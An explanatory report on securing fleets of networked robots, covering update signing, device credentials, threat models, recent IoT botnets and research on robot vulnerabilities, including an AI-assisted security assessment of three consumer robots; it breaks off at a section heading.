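# Securing fleets of networked robots: updates, keys and long-lived compromise

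## How a robot fleet is built and what its machines trust

A robot fleet is a large number of machines, of one or a few models, that share software, cloud services and an operator or maker. The machines can be robotaxis, delivery robots, drones, humanoids or vacuum cleaners. They are also called physical AI agents, because they sense their surroundings, use learned models to decide what to do, and move. Here, "robot" includes self-driving cars and drones. Securing a fleet means making sure that, for as long as the machines stay in use, only the right people can command them and only the maker's software runs on them.

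Sharing makes a fleet cheap to run, but it also lets one mistake reach every machine. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that a certificate copied from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others across the same cloud region. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* says that intruders seldom start with the robot itself. Easier ways in are stolen credentials, the console staff use to manage the fleet, the cloud services and the update channel. The article relies on an executive at ESET, a company that sells security software, and gives no count of break-ins. Its reasoning mostly holds without one, because an intruder who breaks into the console may gain control of the whole fleet instead of a single robot.

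### One command, from a phone to the motors

A hypothetical company runs 10,000 delivery robots, all the same model. A customer uses the company's phone app to ask robot 4,217 to come to the side entrance.

The app checks that the server it has reached belongs to the company, then sends the request to the fleet manager, the cloud software that tracks every robot, its position, its current job and who may command it. Staff use the same software through a web console. The fleet manager trusts whoever has logged in and cannot easily distinguish a dispatcher from a thief using the dispatcher's password.

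From there the command goes to a message broker, a server that passes messages between devices and cloud services, often by a protocol called MQTT. Each message carries a topic, roughly like an address, and each robot subscribes to its own topics. The robot opens the connection and keeps it open, since mobile networks and home routers usually block connections that start from outside. When it connects, the robot proves its identity with a secret called its device credential. The broker checks that secret and then looks up what its holder may read and send. These checks are separate, so a maker can implement one correctly and the other badly. The broker identifies a robot only by its secret, so it treats a laptop that holds robot 4,217's secret as robot 4,217.

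The on-board computer receives the message. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of 89 studies of humanoid security, describes machines that depend on fairly ordinary networked software: the Linux operating system, updates delivered over a network, and the Robot Operating System (ROS), which despite its name is a layer of software that carries messages between programs. A delivery robot could work the same way. One program turns the customer's request into a destination, learned models read the cameras and plan a path, and another program turns the path into wheel speeds. In many designs these programs trust each other completely and also trust whatever the broker delivers. Anyone with root access, which is full control of the operating system, can therefore skip the earlier steps and send wheel speeds directly.

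The last components are the motor controllers, small processors that sit next to the motors and run their own firmware (the low-level software stored on a device, including what starts it up). They receive a target speed or force many times a second over an internal cable and adjust the current to match. A typical controller acts on any well-formed message on that cable, but it can enforce a fixed limit, such as a top speed or a stop when the bumper touches something. Juraj Janosik, the ESET executive whom Computer Weekly interviewed, wants emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits to stay under fixed rules that the learned model cannot override. His concern is mainly unpredictable AI, but the same separation also helps against intruders. If an update can rewrite the controller's firmware, however, a malicious update could change or remove the limit.

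Surve and colleagues divide a humanoid into seven layers: the physical body, sensing, data processing, middleware (the message-carrying software), decision-making, applications and the interface with people. The security problems in the studies they reviewed cluster at the boundaries between layers. This is plausible because, as with the delivery robot's command, one component acts on another's output at every handover, often without checking it.

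### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The checks that do exist use a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A delivery robot can hash an update it has downloaded and compare the result with the published hash to check that the file arrived intact. This comparison won't detect tampering if an attacker replaces both the file and the published hash.

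A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys. The maker keeps the secret key and gives the public key to every robot. With H for the hash function and m for the update, the maker computes s = Sign(secret key, H(m)), and the robot runs Verify(public key, H(m), s), which returns true or false. So a robot refuses an update if even one byte has changed since the maker signed it. An attacker who reads the public key out of a robot can't use it to sign updates, because it only checks signatures. A valid signature shows that someone used the secret key on exactly this file, but not that they had permission or that the software is any good.

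The broker relies on certificates to tell which public key belongs to which robot. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named device or organisation, and it usually has an expiry date. When robot 4,217 connects, it sends the broker a certificate with its name and public key, then signs a fresh piece of data from the connection to prove that it holds the matching secret key. News reports often use "certificate" to mean the certificate and the secret key together, but the certificate alone is public, and a thief who copies only that cannot pass as the robot.

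All these checks depend on a root of trust, which is the hardware, code and keys that a device relies on without being able to check them. In the delivery robot, it might be start-up code that the chip's manufacturer built permanently into the chip, plus a fingerprint of the robot maker's public key that the factory wrote once and nobody can overwrite.

Secure boot builds on that foundation by having each stage of start-up check the signature of the next before running it. The fixed code checks the boot loader, the boot loader checks the core of the operating system, and so on. If someone opens a parked delivery robot and swaps in storage with altered system software, the robot will not start. Secure boot gives less protection once the robot is running, because an intruder can exploit a flaw in genuine, correctly signed software without changing any file that the start-up checks would catch.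 A robot also contains many processors, and secure boot on the main computer does not show that the motor controllers are running genuine software.

### One update, from the developer to the motors

Suppose a developer corrects how the robots judge kerb height. The correction travels through the update channel, which consists of the signing, servers, delivery and checks between the developer's build and the software installed on the device.

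A build server turns the source code into an installable file. The signing service then hashes the file and signs the hash with the signing key, the secret key that marks software as genuine. A careful maker keeps this key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that produces signatures without releasing the key. The module makes the key very hard to copy, but an intruder on the build server can still get a valid signature on malicious software if the signing service accepts every request from that server.

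The signed file goes to the update server, which stores it and selects the robots that will receive it. The robots do not have to trust the server about what is in the file, because an intruder who breaks into the server still cannot forge a signature. The intruder can, however, interfere with which genuine version a robot gets and when.

While parked and charging, one robot in a fleet downloads an over-the-air (OTA) update, which is new software delivered through a network. The robot checks the signature, writes the new version to a spare part of its storage and restarts, and secure boot checks the signatures again during startup. The main on-board computer then sends new firmware to the motor controllers. Some controllers check a signature themselves, but others install whatever the main computer sends, so anyone with root access to that computer also controls their firmware. The learned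 model that recognises kerbs is also a file, and the maker may ship it by the same route or a separate one. If the separate route has no signatures, the robot can pass every software check while steering with a model that an attacker has substituted.

### Two kinds of key

Signing keys are used to prove that software is genuine, while device credentials identify the machine that is communicating. People new to the subject often confuse the two, and a maker can protect one very well while neglecting the other.

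The delivery company needs perhaps a handful of signing keys, which stay at the maker and are used only for releases, and 10,000 device credentials, one inside each robot, which are used every time the robot connects. Someone who takes a robot apart cannot get a signing key, because the robot holds only the public half, but may well get the device credential unless the chip keeps it where software cannot read it. A thief with one device credential should be able to impersonate only that robot, though this depends on the permissions at the broker. A thief with a signing key can make software that all 10,000 robots accept as genuine, and then needs only a way to deliver it. Even flawless signing does not stop an impostor from sending ordinary commands, because driving a robot to the wrong address requires no new software.

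| Component | What it takes on trust | Keys it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app or staff console | The server's certificate | A person's login |
| Fleet manager | Anyone who has logged in | Logins of customers and staff |
| Message broker | Any holder of a valid device credential, within that credential's permissions | Certificates that match the device credentials |
| On-board computer | Commands from the broker; software with a valid signature | Its own device credential; the maker's public key |
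| Motor controllers | Messages on the internal cable | Often none |
| Signing service | Requests from the build server and release staff | The signing key |
| Update server | The maker's instructions on who gets which version | Its own server certificate |

### What is different about robots

Phones and thermostats use much of this machinery too. Robots in a fleet, like phones, run identical software and so share its flaws. In a fleet of 10,000, an attack that works on one robot will probably work on the other 9,999, though one update can also fix them all. Computer Weekly notes that central monitoring and over-the-air (OTA) updates let an operator improve thousands of machines at once, but also give an attacker leverage over those machines.

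The bigger difference is that robots move. A laptop that restarts at a bad moment loses some work, but a delivery robot that restarts halfway over a crossing becomes an obstacle in the road. Both attacks and defensive measures can cause this, so an operator who suspects a break-in cannot simply switch off the whole fleet to investigate.

Robots also carry cameras and microphones into homes, hospitals and workplaces, and many build maps as they go. The robots themselves are physically exposed too. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less", meaning that they work outside secured sites where anyone can walk up to them. Unlike a server in a locked room, a delivery robot can be standing on the pavement at night, where a passer-by could reach its circuit boards by removing a few screws.

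Robots can also lose their connection in lifts and basements, and some spend months boxed in a warehouse. An operator who revokes a key therefore cannot count on every robot receiving the notice that day. A robot that has been off for a year may come back with an expired certificate and the wrong time on its clock, so it cannot check which certificates are still valid.

### How many robots, and for how long

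Robotaxi fleets still number in the thousands. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The article also cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo's Chinese competitor Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*.

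Humanoids are scarcer than the attention they get suggests. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, compared with almost 250,000 professional service robots and 34.2 million consumer robots (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*). These figures cover sales by a sample of 238 suppliers. IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry, and they do not show how many robots are in use.

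Household cleaning robots are far more numerous. Makers shipped 32.72 million of them in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC that Roborock (2026) published in March. Roborock itself accounted for 5.8 million, or about 10,000 every 15 hours. A later IDC count, in a September release from Roborock (2026), put shipments of robot vacuums alone at 7.885 million in the second quarter of 2026. Counts of vacuums online are harder to find, but The Hacker News reported that the researcher who studied the Shark machines saw 1,517,605 different serial numbers in one cloud region within 24 hours.

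The best data on service life is for cars. The average car or light truck on US roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), and the average reached 13 years for the first time in 2026, according to Herald Economy's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026). British cars are younger, averaging nine years and ten months according to SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing*. These are the ages of vehicles still in use, so full service lives are longer. S&P Global Mobility counts 289 million US vehicles and a scrappage rate of 4.5% a year, which in a fleet of constant size would mean an average life of 1/0.045, or about 22 years. Dividing the 289 million by the roughly 16 million new registrations a year gives 18 years, and on either estimate a car can easily outlast the company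 that wrote its software.

The commonly used figure for an industrial robot's service life has not been measured very well. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) explains that IFR assumes 12 years, that a pilot study in 2000 pointed to closer to 15, and that the newer low-cost robots will probably last less than five. For most countries, IFR estimates the number of robots in use by adding up 12 years of installations, so the record 5 million industrial robots reported in IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) presumably depends on the same assumption.

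The hypothetical delivery company also keeps each robot in service for 12 years. That may be too long for a machine that bumps over kerbs all day, but a long estimate is sensible here because security arrangements that hold for 12 years will also hold for five. Over that period, its 10,000 robots provide 120,000 robot-years of service. If the company replaces them at an even rate, about 833 retire each year, and the robots in service at any time come from 12 different years of production. One update a month means 144 updates over a robot's life and 1.44 million installations across the fleet. A robot that enters service in December 2026 will still be checking its start-up software against what the factory wrote into its chip when it retires in December 2038.

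## Deciding which attackers and consequences to plan for

A threat model is a written list of possible attackers, what each one wants, what access each starts with and the worst each could achieve. For a fleet, the worst result should describe the whole fleet, because a list drawn up robot by robot misses whatever the robots share. The delivery company's threat model might include a criminal who wants to rent out internet connections, starts on a depot's Wi-Fi, and at worst keeps software running on all 10,000 robots for years. Colleagues can check each part of that entry, which they couldn't do if it only said "hackers could take over the robots". They can ask whether the depot Wi-Fi gives access to the robots, how one infected robot would lead to the next, and who would notice.

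### Criminals who want the internet connection

The criminals who hijack the largest numbers of connected devices mostly don't care what the devices do. They build botnets, large groups of hijacked devices that one operator controls, and rent them out. Some customers want distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with junk traffic until it goes down. Others want residential proxies, which relay a stranger's traffic through a household's connection so that it looks like home browsing.

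By October 2025 a botnet called Aisuru had spread to at least 700,000 devices, such as poorly secured routers and cameras, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Its operators were by then moving from DDoS attacks to the steadier business of renting devices to proxy services. The security company HUMAN counted at least a million Android devices infected by BadBox 2.0, according to The Record's *Off-brand IoT devices are still vulnerable to BadBox botnet, FBI says*. The buyers were often not at fault, because criminals loaded the malicious software before the sale or infected the device during set-up, according to the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025). The affected products included TV streaming boxes, digital picture frames and aftermarket car entertainment systems.

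Kimwolf is the most worrying of the recent botnets for anyone who runs robots, because it reached devices behind home routers. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security firm Synthient, worked out its method. Proxy services sell access to other people's phones and TV boxes as relays. IPIDEA, the largest of these services, failed to stop customers from using a relay to reach other devices on the same home network. Many of those devices had shipped with a diagnostic service switched on and no login required. A guest's phone with an app that turned it into a relay could therefore expose every such device in the house.

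Synthient counted more than 2 million devices infected by Kimwolf, about two-thirds of them Android TV boxes. The Chinese firm XLab saw 2.7 million IP addresses but estimated about 1.8 million devices, because home IP addresses change over time. After one attempt to take down Kimwolf's control servers, Brundage watched the botnet grow back from almost nothing to 2 million devices in a couple of days.

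In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026) reports that the four botnets had hijacked more than 3 million devices in total, that the largest attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, and that some attackers demanded extortion payments. Two months later Canadian authorities arrested a 23-year-old whom U.S. prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026). The arrest doesn't end the use of Kimwolf's way of spreading, which other botnets had already copied by March, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026).

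A botnet is also a fleet with a management console, and criminals attack each other's botnets. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in January 2026 Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot indicating that they had broken into the control panel of BadBox 2.0. If the screenshot was genuine, one break-in may have given them access to a second botnet that others had spent years assembling.

A delivery robot has a full computer and a mobile data connection and is charged regularly, so it would suit a botnet at least as well as a digital picture frame does. The botnet's operator might never learn that the device was a robot, in which case any danger to people nearby would be accidental. For example, junk traffic could keep the processor or the network so busy that a stop command arrived late.

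### States, saboteurs, insiders and the maker

Unlike someone who sells DDoS attacks, a state that wants lasting access gains most when nothing visible happens for years. In October 2026 the United States seized tools that a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, had provided for scanning and breaking into critical infrastructure (Woollacott, 2026, *US seizes vulnerability scanning and spear phishing tools used by China-sponsored hackers*). Ordinary devices can provide cover for such work, as hijacked office routers did in the KV botnet. A state may not need to hijack the devices itself, because criminals sell access and their botnets reach useful places. Krebs on Security (2026), for example, found that Kimwolf was surprisingly common in government and corporate networks.

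A state that compromises robots gains cameras and maps as well as a network connection. The researcher Andreas Makris found that he could control every active robot mower made by Yarbo. He located three of them near an important power plant, and one appeared to belong to a nuclear security analyst (SlashGear, *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*). The delivery company should assume that the worst outcome of a state attack is undetected access to all 10,000 robots, with the ability to stop them whenever the state chooses.

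Saboteurs want to stop the fleet, or to extort money by threatening to. They may start with only a published flaw and a robot they can walk up to. They are easier to detect than state attackers, but detection may come too late because a fleet-wide stop command does its damage within seconds.

Insiders already have access that other attackers must steal. In 2010, police in Austin, Texas, said that a man laid off by a car dealership had used a former colleague's password to enter its system for immobilising the cars of customers who missed payments. *Wired* reported that he had disabled more than 100 cars. Cancelling his own login had not stopped him. In the delivery company, the insiders include dispatchers, release engineers and contractors. The threat model should list each role separately, because a dispatcher can send robots to the wrong place, while a release engineer can change the software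 the robots run.

The maker also belongs on the list of attackers, since it holds the signing keys and often has remote access for support staff. Yarbo told Makris that the access he had found was deliberate and meant for fixing customers' machines remotely. Even if the maker has good intentions, operators are still at risk, because anyone who breaks into the maker gains the same powers.

### What a count of flaws can tell a planner

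Security researchers have published many flaws that these attackers could use. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for instance by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require some access to the machine's software first.

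Most of those records aren't specific to robots. Of the 255 that are, attackers could exploit 167 over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. It also judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, though this is an assessment of potential effects, not a record of actual harm.

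These figures are good evidence that a fleet's threat model shouldn't begin with an attacker who has physical access to a robot. They are weaker evidence on almost everything else, because the database contains only what researchers chose to examine and publish. A popular robot dog may have many records while a warehouse robot that nobody outside the factory has tested has none. "No confirmed fix" can also mean that the maker repaired the flaw quietly. The security firm VicOne helped build the database. Its researchers also organise the group's hacking event, according to the profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. A security firm has some interest in robots looking insecure, but the entries are public, so anyone can check them.

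The count of robot records is least useful for estimating attacks. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, confirmed that 14 of 1,061 flaws people had discovered with the help of AI in the first half of 2026 were exploited. That is 1.3%, roughly the rate for flaws in general (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). At that rate, about three of the 255 robot records would describe exploited flaws. The rate may well be lower for robots, since a third of the attacks VulnCheck recorded hit systems for managing websites, which criminals already know how to make money from. But the attacks that do happen are coming sooner. The median time from disclosure to first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, and about 23% came on or before the day of disclosure. If a flaw is exploited, a company that takes three months to test and ship a fix would, more often than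 not, ship it after the first attack.

Chen, Der and colleagues measured exposure by scanning the whole IPv4 address space, the older and still very common system of internet addresses, for robots running ROS that anyone online could reach. The results of such a scan are closer to what an attacker sees than a list of published flaws is, but they don't show whether anyone has broken into the robots.

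### An AI agent and three consumer robots

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that, because of AI, threat models can no longer assume robot expertise is rare. They gave an AI agent called CAI the product names of a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and a HOBOT window cleaner, but no documentation or earlier research. The agent looked for network and radio interfaces, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built a working demonstration of each flaw. Human operators guided the process and stepped in when tests reached the makers' cloud services.

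The team reports 38 flaws: nine in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The whole mower fleet shared a credential, and two of the robots accepted unsigned updates. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), one co-author's account, lists 16 of the flaws as critical, 14 as high, six as medium and two as low severity.

The authors scored the flaws themselves, using a standard system that IOActive considers poor at capturing physical harm. They had no working demonstration for two of the exoskeleton flaws, and they saw one of the window cleaner's flaws only once. The claim about speed is weaker. The paper compares about seven hours of the agent's time with an estimated 33 hours for human experts, but the authors say that their timings are not controlled measurements. An outside team that examined the exoskeleton by hand got similar results in about five hours, which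 does not suggest that the job used to take months. Alias Robotics and IOActive also have a commercial interest. Several of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and a defensive product that the paper recommends extending with AI, and IOActive sells security assessments.

Even with these objections, an agent with some human guidance found serious flaws in three products on sale, starting from their names. The flaws were basic, such as interfaces with no login at all, and IOActive notes that its researchers found the same kinds in 2017, when they reported nearly 50 flaws across more than a dozen robots. The paper's results may therefore reflect the robots' poor security as much as the agent's skill, but the difference hardly matters to a planner. Similarly, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in a more recent test by Anthropic, Claude models simply pointed at a body of code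 found 11 of 21 known bugs without hints. The delivery company should delete "would need a robotics specialist" wherever it appears in the access column of its threat model.

The mower also had an open diagnostic service of the same kind that Kimwolf used to get into TV boxes. Kimwolf's software was written for Android and the mower runs another version of Linux, so the software would have needed changes to infect the mower.

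### When many vehicles stop at once

A mass stoppage is the physical consequence that a planner can estimate most easily. In *Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles* (2019), the physicist Skanda Vivek and colleagues modelled what would happen if an attacker suddenly disabled a share of the cars in Manhattan, leaving them stopped in the road. They used percolation theory, which describes when blocked links split a network into disconnected pieces.

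A simplified calculation shows why the share of stalled cars matters. Divide a three-lane street into rows of three car-sized slots, and let p be the chance that a slot holds a stalled car. A row is impassable when all three slots hold stalled cars, which has probability p³. In a street of N rows, the chance of at least one impassable row is 1 − (1 − p³)^N. Suppose the street has 25 rows and cars fill half the slots. If hackers stall 20% of the cars, p is 0.1 and the chance of a blocked street is about 2.5%. If they stall 10%, p is 0.05 and the chance is about 0.3%. Halving the number of hacked cars therefore cuts the chance of a blockage to about an eighth. The true chances are higher, because slightly staggered cars can also close a road, but they rise about as steeply with the share of stalled cars.

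Vivek and colleagues found that disabling about 20% of cars at rush hour would split Manhattan into small areas with no way to drive between them, and that disabling about 10% would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through. They modeled the stalled cars as spread at random and each road as either open or blocked. The model leaves out crashes, traffic spilling from blocked roads onto others, and an attacker who picks the worst junctions, all of which would lower the percentages needed. The estimates also cover only the immediate aftermath, before anyone moves the stalled cars.

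Robotaxi fleets are still too small for this. If 50,000 cars were driving in a city centre, 10% would be 5,000, more than Waymo's entire fleet in October 2026. A large carmaker that can update every car it has sold in a region comes much closer to having enough cars.

Smaller stoppages have already happened without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed. An attacker could try to cause the same kind of stoppage without breaking into any car, by overloading or disconnecting the service that answers those requests. The cars in San Francisco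 also clustered where traffic lights had failed, whereas the Manhattan model spreads them randomly, so a few badly placed vehicles can do more damage than the model's percentages imply.

The delivery company's robots would be smaller obstacles, but just as badly placed. If 2% of them were on crossings when a false stop command arrived, 200 robots would stop in the road.

### How often criminals attack robots

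There is little public evidence of criminals attacking robots in the field. In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US homes and shouted abuse through the speakers, Australia's ABC News reported that October. The Austin case involved ordinary cars with an added device. Most other well-known cases are the work of researchers, including the robot ransomware that IOActive's researchers wrote as a demonstration in 2018. There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark vacuum flaw, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. When Universal Robots fixed a critical flaw in the software of its factory robots in 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used it, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*.

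Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found an outside connection to the mower maker's message broker that had lasted 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. They don't say who was behind it, so it is hard to classify. It could have been a contractor, another researcher or a thief.

The short list does not prove that robots are safe. The botnet reports list routers, cameras, video recorders and TV boxes, but an infected robot vacuum shares its home's public internet address with every other device there, so from outside it may be indistinguishable from an infected TV box. Owners are unlikely to notice either. The Popa botnet, which Krebs on Security described in June 2026, had been relaying traffic through millions of TV boxes for four years. The evidence suggests that criminals attack cheap connected devices on an enormous scale and that many robots have the same weaknesses, but nobody has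 yet shown criminals making much money from robots. The delivery company should therefore plan for botnets as likely and deliberate physical sabotage as possible, though it has no good way to estimate how likely sabotage is.

### Ranking the threats to 10,000 robots

Because likelihoods are so uncertain, it makes sense to rank threats first by how many robots an attacker can reach by stealing one thing, which the company can work out from its own design. The table assumes 20 depots with 500 robots each. Where several thefts reach the whole fleet, the hardest to undo comes first.

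| Rank | What the attacker steals | Robots reached | What the attacker can then do | Likeliest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An account that can approve and publish updates | 10,000 | Replace the software and stay | State, insider |
| 2 | A device credential that works for every robot | 10,000 | Send commands and read data until the company replaces it everywhere | Criminal, saboteur |
| 3 | An administrator's login to the fleet manager | 10,000 | Send commands until the company closes the account | Insider, saboteur |
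| 4 | The signing key alone | None at first; up to 10,000 with a way to deliver updates | Produce software that every robot accepts | State |
| 5 | A dispatcher's login for one depot | 500 | Misdirect or stop robots | Criminal, insider |
| 6 | Control of one robot that has a wormable flaw | 1 at first; perhaps 500 overnight in a depot | Spread without further thefts | Criminal |
| 7 | One robot's own credential, with narrow permissions | 1 | Impersonate that robot | Passer-by, researcher |

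A wormable flaw lets a compromised robot infect another without human help, so the infection would pause at 500 robots, then spread further if infected robots moved between depots. Ranking the signing key fourth is also a little misleading, because a maker that relies on signatures has less reason to guard its update server closely.

The gap between ranks 2 and 7 comes entirely from design. Suppose a thief needs 20 minutes to open a parked robot and copy its credential. If the fleet shares one credential, that is enough to compromise every robot. If each of the 10,000 robots has its own properly limited credential, the thief would need 10,000 × 20 minutes, or about 3,300 hours, and would have to find every robot first.

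Once the company has its own incident records, it can also account for how often each kind of theft happens. Suppose thieves get a dispatcher's login five times a year and a publishing account once in 20 years. The dispatchers' logins would then expose 5 × 500 = 2,500 robots a year on average, and the publishing account 10,000 ÷ 20 = 500. On these invented figures, stolen dispatcher logins expose five times as many robots, which would justify spending money on better logins for dispatchers. But the company can cancel a dispatcher's login in a minute, whereas an attacker who has replaced the software on 10,000 robots may also have replaced the component that would accept a repair.

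## Giving each robot its own credentials and limiting what they permit

To keep a stolen credential from giving access to other robots, a maker has to give each robot its own secret, and the servers have to check what the holder of that secret may do. Proving identity is called authentication, and granting permission is called authorisation. A maker that fails at either can expose its whole fleet. The Chinese robot maker Unitree failed at both, because several of its models shared a Bluetooth key and its cloud service did not check ownership.

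### From the factory to the first owner

Each robot gets its identity on the production line, where a protected chip on its circuit board generates a key pair and releases only the public key. Some factories instead generate the keys on a computer and load them into the robots. This is faster, but the computer then handles every robot's private key, and anyone who copies those keys can impersonate the whole fleet without touching a robot.

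Generating keys inside the device can also go wrong if the device has too little randomness. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger and colleagues scanned the internet and computed the secret keys of about 0.5% of the servers they found using TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. Most of the affected servers were routers and similar devices. A maker can catch the crudest cases by checking that all 10,000 public keys are different.

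The factory then signs a certificate that ties the robot's public key to its serial number. IEEE 802.1AR, the main standard for device identity, calls this the initial device identifier. It should last as long as the robot, so the standard recommends an expiry date of 31 December 9999. The owner issues a second certificate, the local identifier, which it can also renew and delete. Robot 4,217 uses its local identifier for everyday work and its initial identifier only to obtain a new local one. If each robot had only the maker's certificate, the delivery company would have to ask the maker every time it wanted to cancel a certificate.

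The key that signs these certificates needs as much protection as a software-signing key, because anyone who has it can create valid identities for robots that don't exist. The broker can limit the damage by accepting only certificates listed for robots the company owns.

When the factory builds a robot, it usually doesn't know who will buy it. FIDO Device Onboard, a standard that the industry group FIDO Alliance released in 2021, handles this with a digital document called an ownership voucher. The maker signs the voucher over to the distributor's public key, and the distributor signs it over to the delivery company's. When someone first switches on the robot, it contacts a directory server to get the address of the company's server. The company's server presents the voucher and proves that it holds the private key matching the last public key named there. The robot checks the chain of signatures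 back to the maker's key, whose fingerprint the factory stored on the robot, and proves its own identity in return. The company's server installs the local certificate only after these checks succeed.

Someone who steals a boxed robot from a lorry therefore can't enrol it with their own server. An intruder on the directory server could send robots to the wrong address, but the robots would reject the server at that address.

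### Renewal, revocation and resale

Suppose the local certificates last 90 days and each robot renews after 60. A fleet of 10,000 robots then needs about 167 renewals a day (10,000 ÷ 60), and the company has 30 days to repair a fault in the renewal system before any active robot's certificate expires. A robot that has spent six months in a warehouse comes back with an expired local certificate, so it uses its initial identity to request a new certificate. The server issues one unless the company has listed that robot as stolen.

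A thief who has copied a robot's local key can renew its certificate just as the robot would, and can keep doing so for years, even if each certificate is short-lived. Expiry helps if renewal also requires something the thief couldn't copy, such as the factory key inside the chip.

An operator can revoke a device credential without reaching the robot, because the broker checks the credential. The company marks robot 4,217's certificate as revoked, and the broker refuses the next connection that uses it. But many brokers check a certificate only when a client connects, so a thief who is already connected may keep his access after the certificate is revoked. The unknown client that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found on the Hookii mower's broker had been connected for 49 days. Revocation therefore has to close open connections as well as block new ones.

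If the company sells 500 robots, it deletes their local identities, withdraws its own staff's permissions and signs new vouchers over to the buyer. The buyer should check that the company's logins no longer work, because pressing a robot's reset button doesn't necessarily change anything on the server.

### What a thief can take from one robot

Robots store their keys in ordinary files or in protected chips. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised security chip, common in PCs, that uses keys without releasing them and can record which software the computer started. A secure element is a smaller chip, like the one in a bank card, that does a similar job with stronger protection against physical probing.

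| Where the key is | Someone who opens the robot | Someone with root access over the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | Copies the key and can use it anywhere until the company revokes it | The same |
| TPM | Normally cannot copy the key; may be able to use it, unless the chip requires the robot to have started approved software | Can use the key while in control of the robot |
| Secure element | Normally cannot copy the key, even with some laboratory equipment; may be able to use it through the robot or by removing the chip | Can use the key while in control of the robot |

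A thief who removes the chip holding a robot's key and wires it to a laptop gets only one working identity, and the robot can no longer connect. If the key is stored in an ordinary file instead, the thief can copy it without anyone noticing, because the robot keeps working.

Security chips can also have flaws. In 2017, Nemec and colleagues showed that a code library from the chipmaker Infineon, used in many TPMs and smart cards, generated weak keys. An attacker could compute the secret key from the public one, at a cost of up to about $40,000 for a common key size. In a fleet of 10,000 robots with those chips, each robot could have had a different key and every key would still have been weak. A robot that will be in service for 12 years therefore needs a way to replace its factory identity too, even if the company never expects to do so.

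Protected chips are worth having, but they don't limit what a credential permits. An intruder with root access can use the chip to prove the robot's identity, then send anything over the resulting connection. If the broker lets robot 4,217 command the other 9,999 robots, an intruder on that robot can command them too, without copying the key.

### Checking permission on every request

A correct rule for the broker might read, "A robot may publish its status only under its own number and may receive only commands addressed to that number." The broker has to take the number from the certificate it has just verified, because a sender can put any number in a message.

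An access rule is too broad if it lets any robot with a valid certificate publish and receive under any robot's number. MQTT makes this mistake easy to exploit, because a client can use a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any name, to subscribe to many topics at once.

Robot 4,217 sends its position, receives its jobs and delivers its parcels under either rule, so ordinary testing won't reveal which one the broker applies. A tester can find an over-broad rule by trying an action that should fail, and automated audits can also detect it. According to The Hacker News, Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose cloud the Shark vacuums use, has a tool that flags this kind of rule and rates it critical. The correct rule ties each topic to the name of the connecting device.

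The people who command robots also need their own credentials with limited permissions. When a dispatcher sends a robot to a new address, the fleet manager should check whether that dispatcher may command that robot at that moment. If it checked only at login, a dispatcher who moved to another depot at lunchtime could still command robots at the old one. Video, maps and remote maintenance often run on separate servers, and each server has to check permissions itself.

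### Shared secrets in Mirai, Hookii and Yarbo

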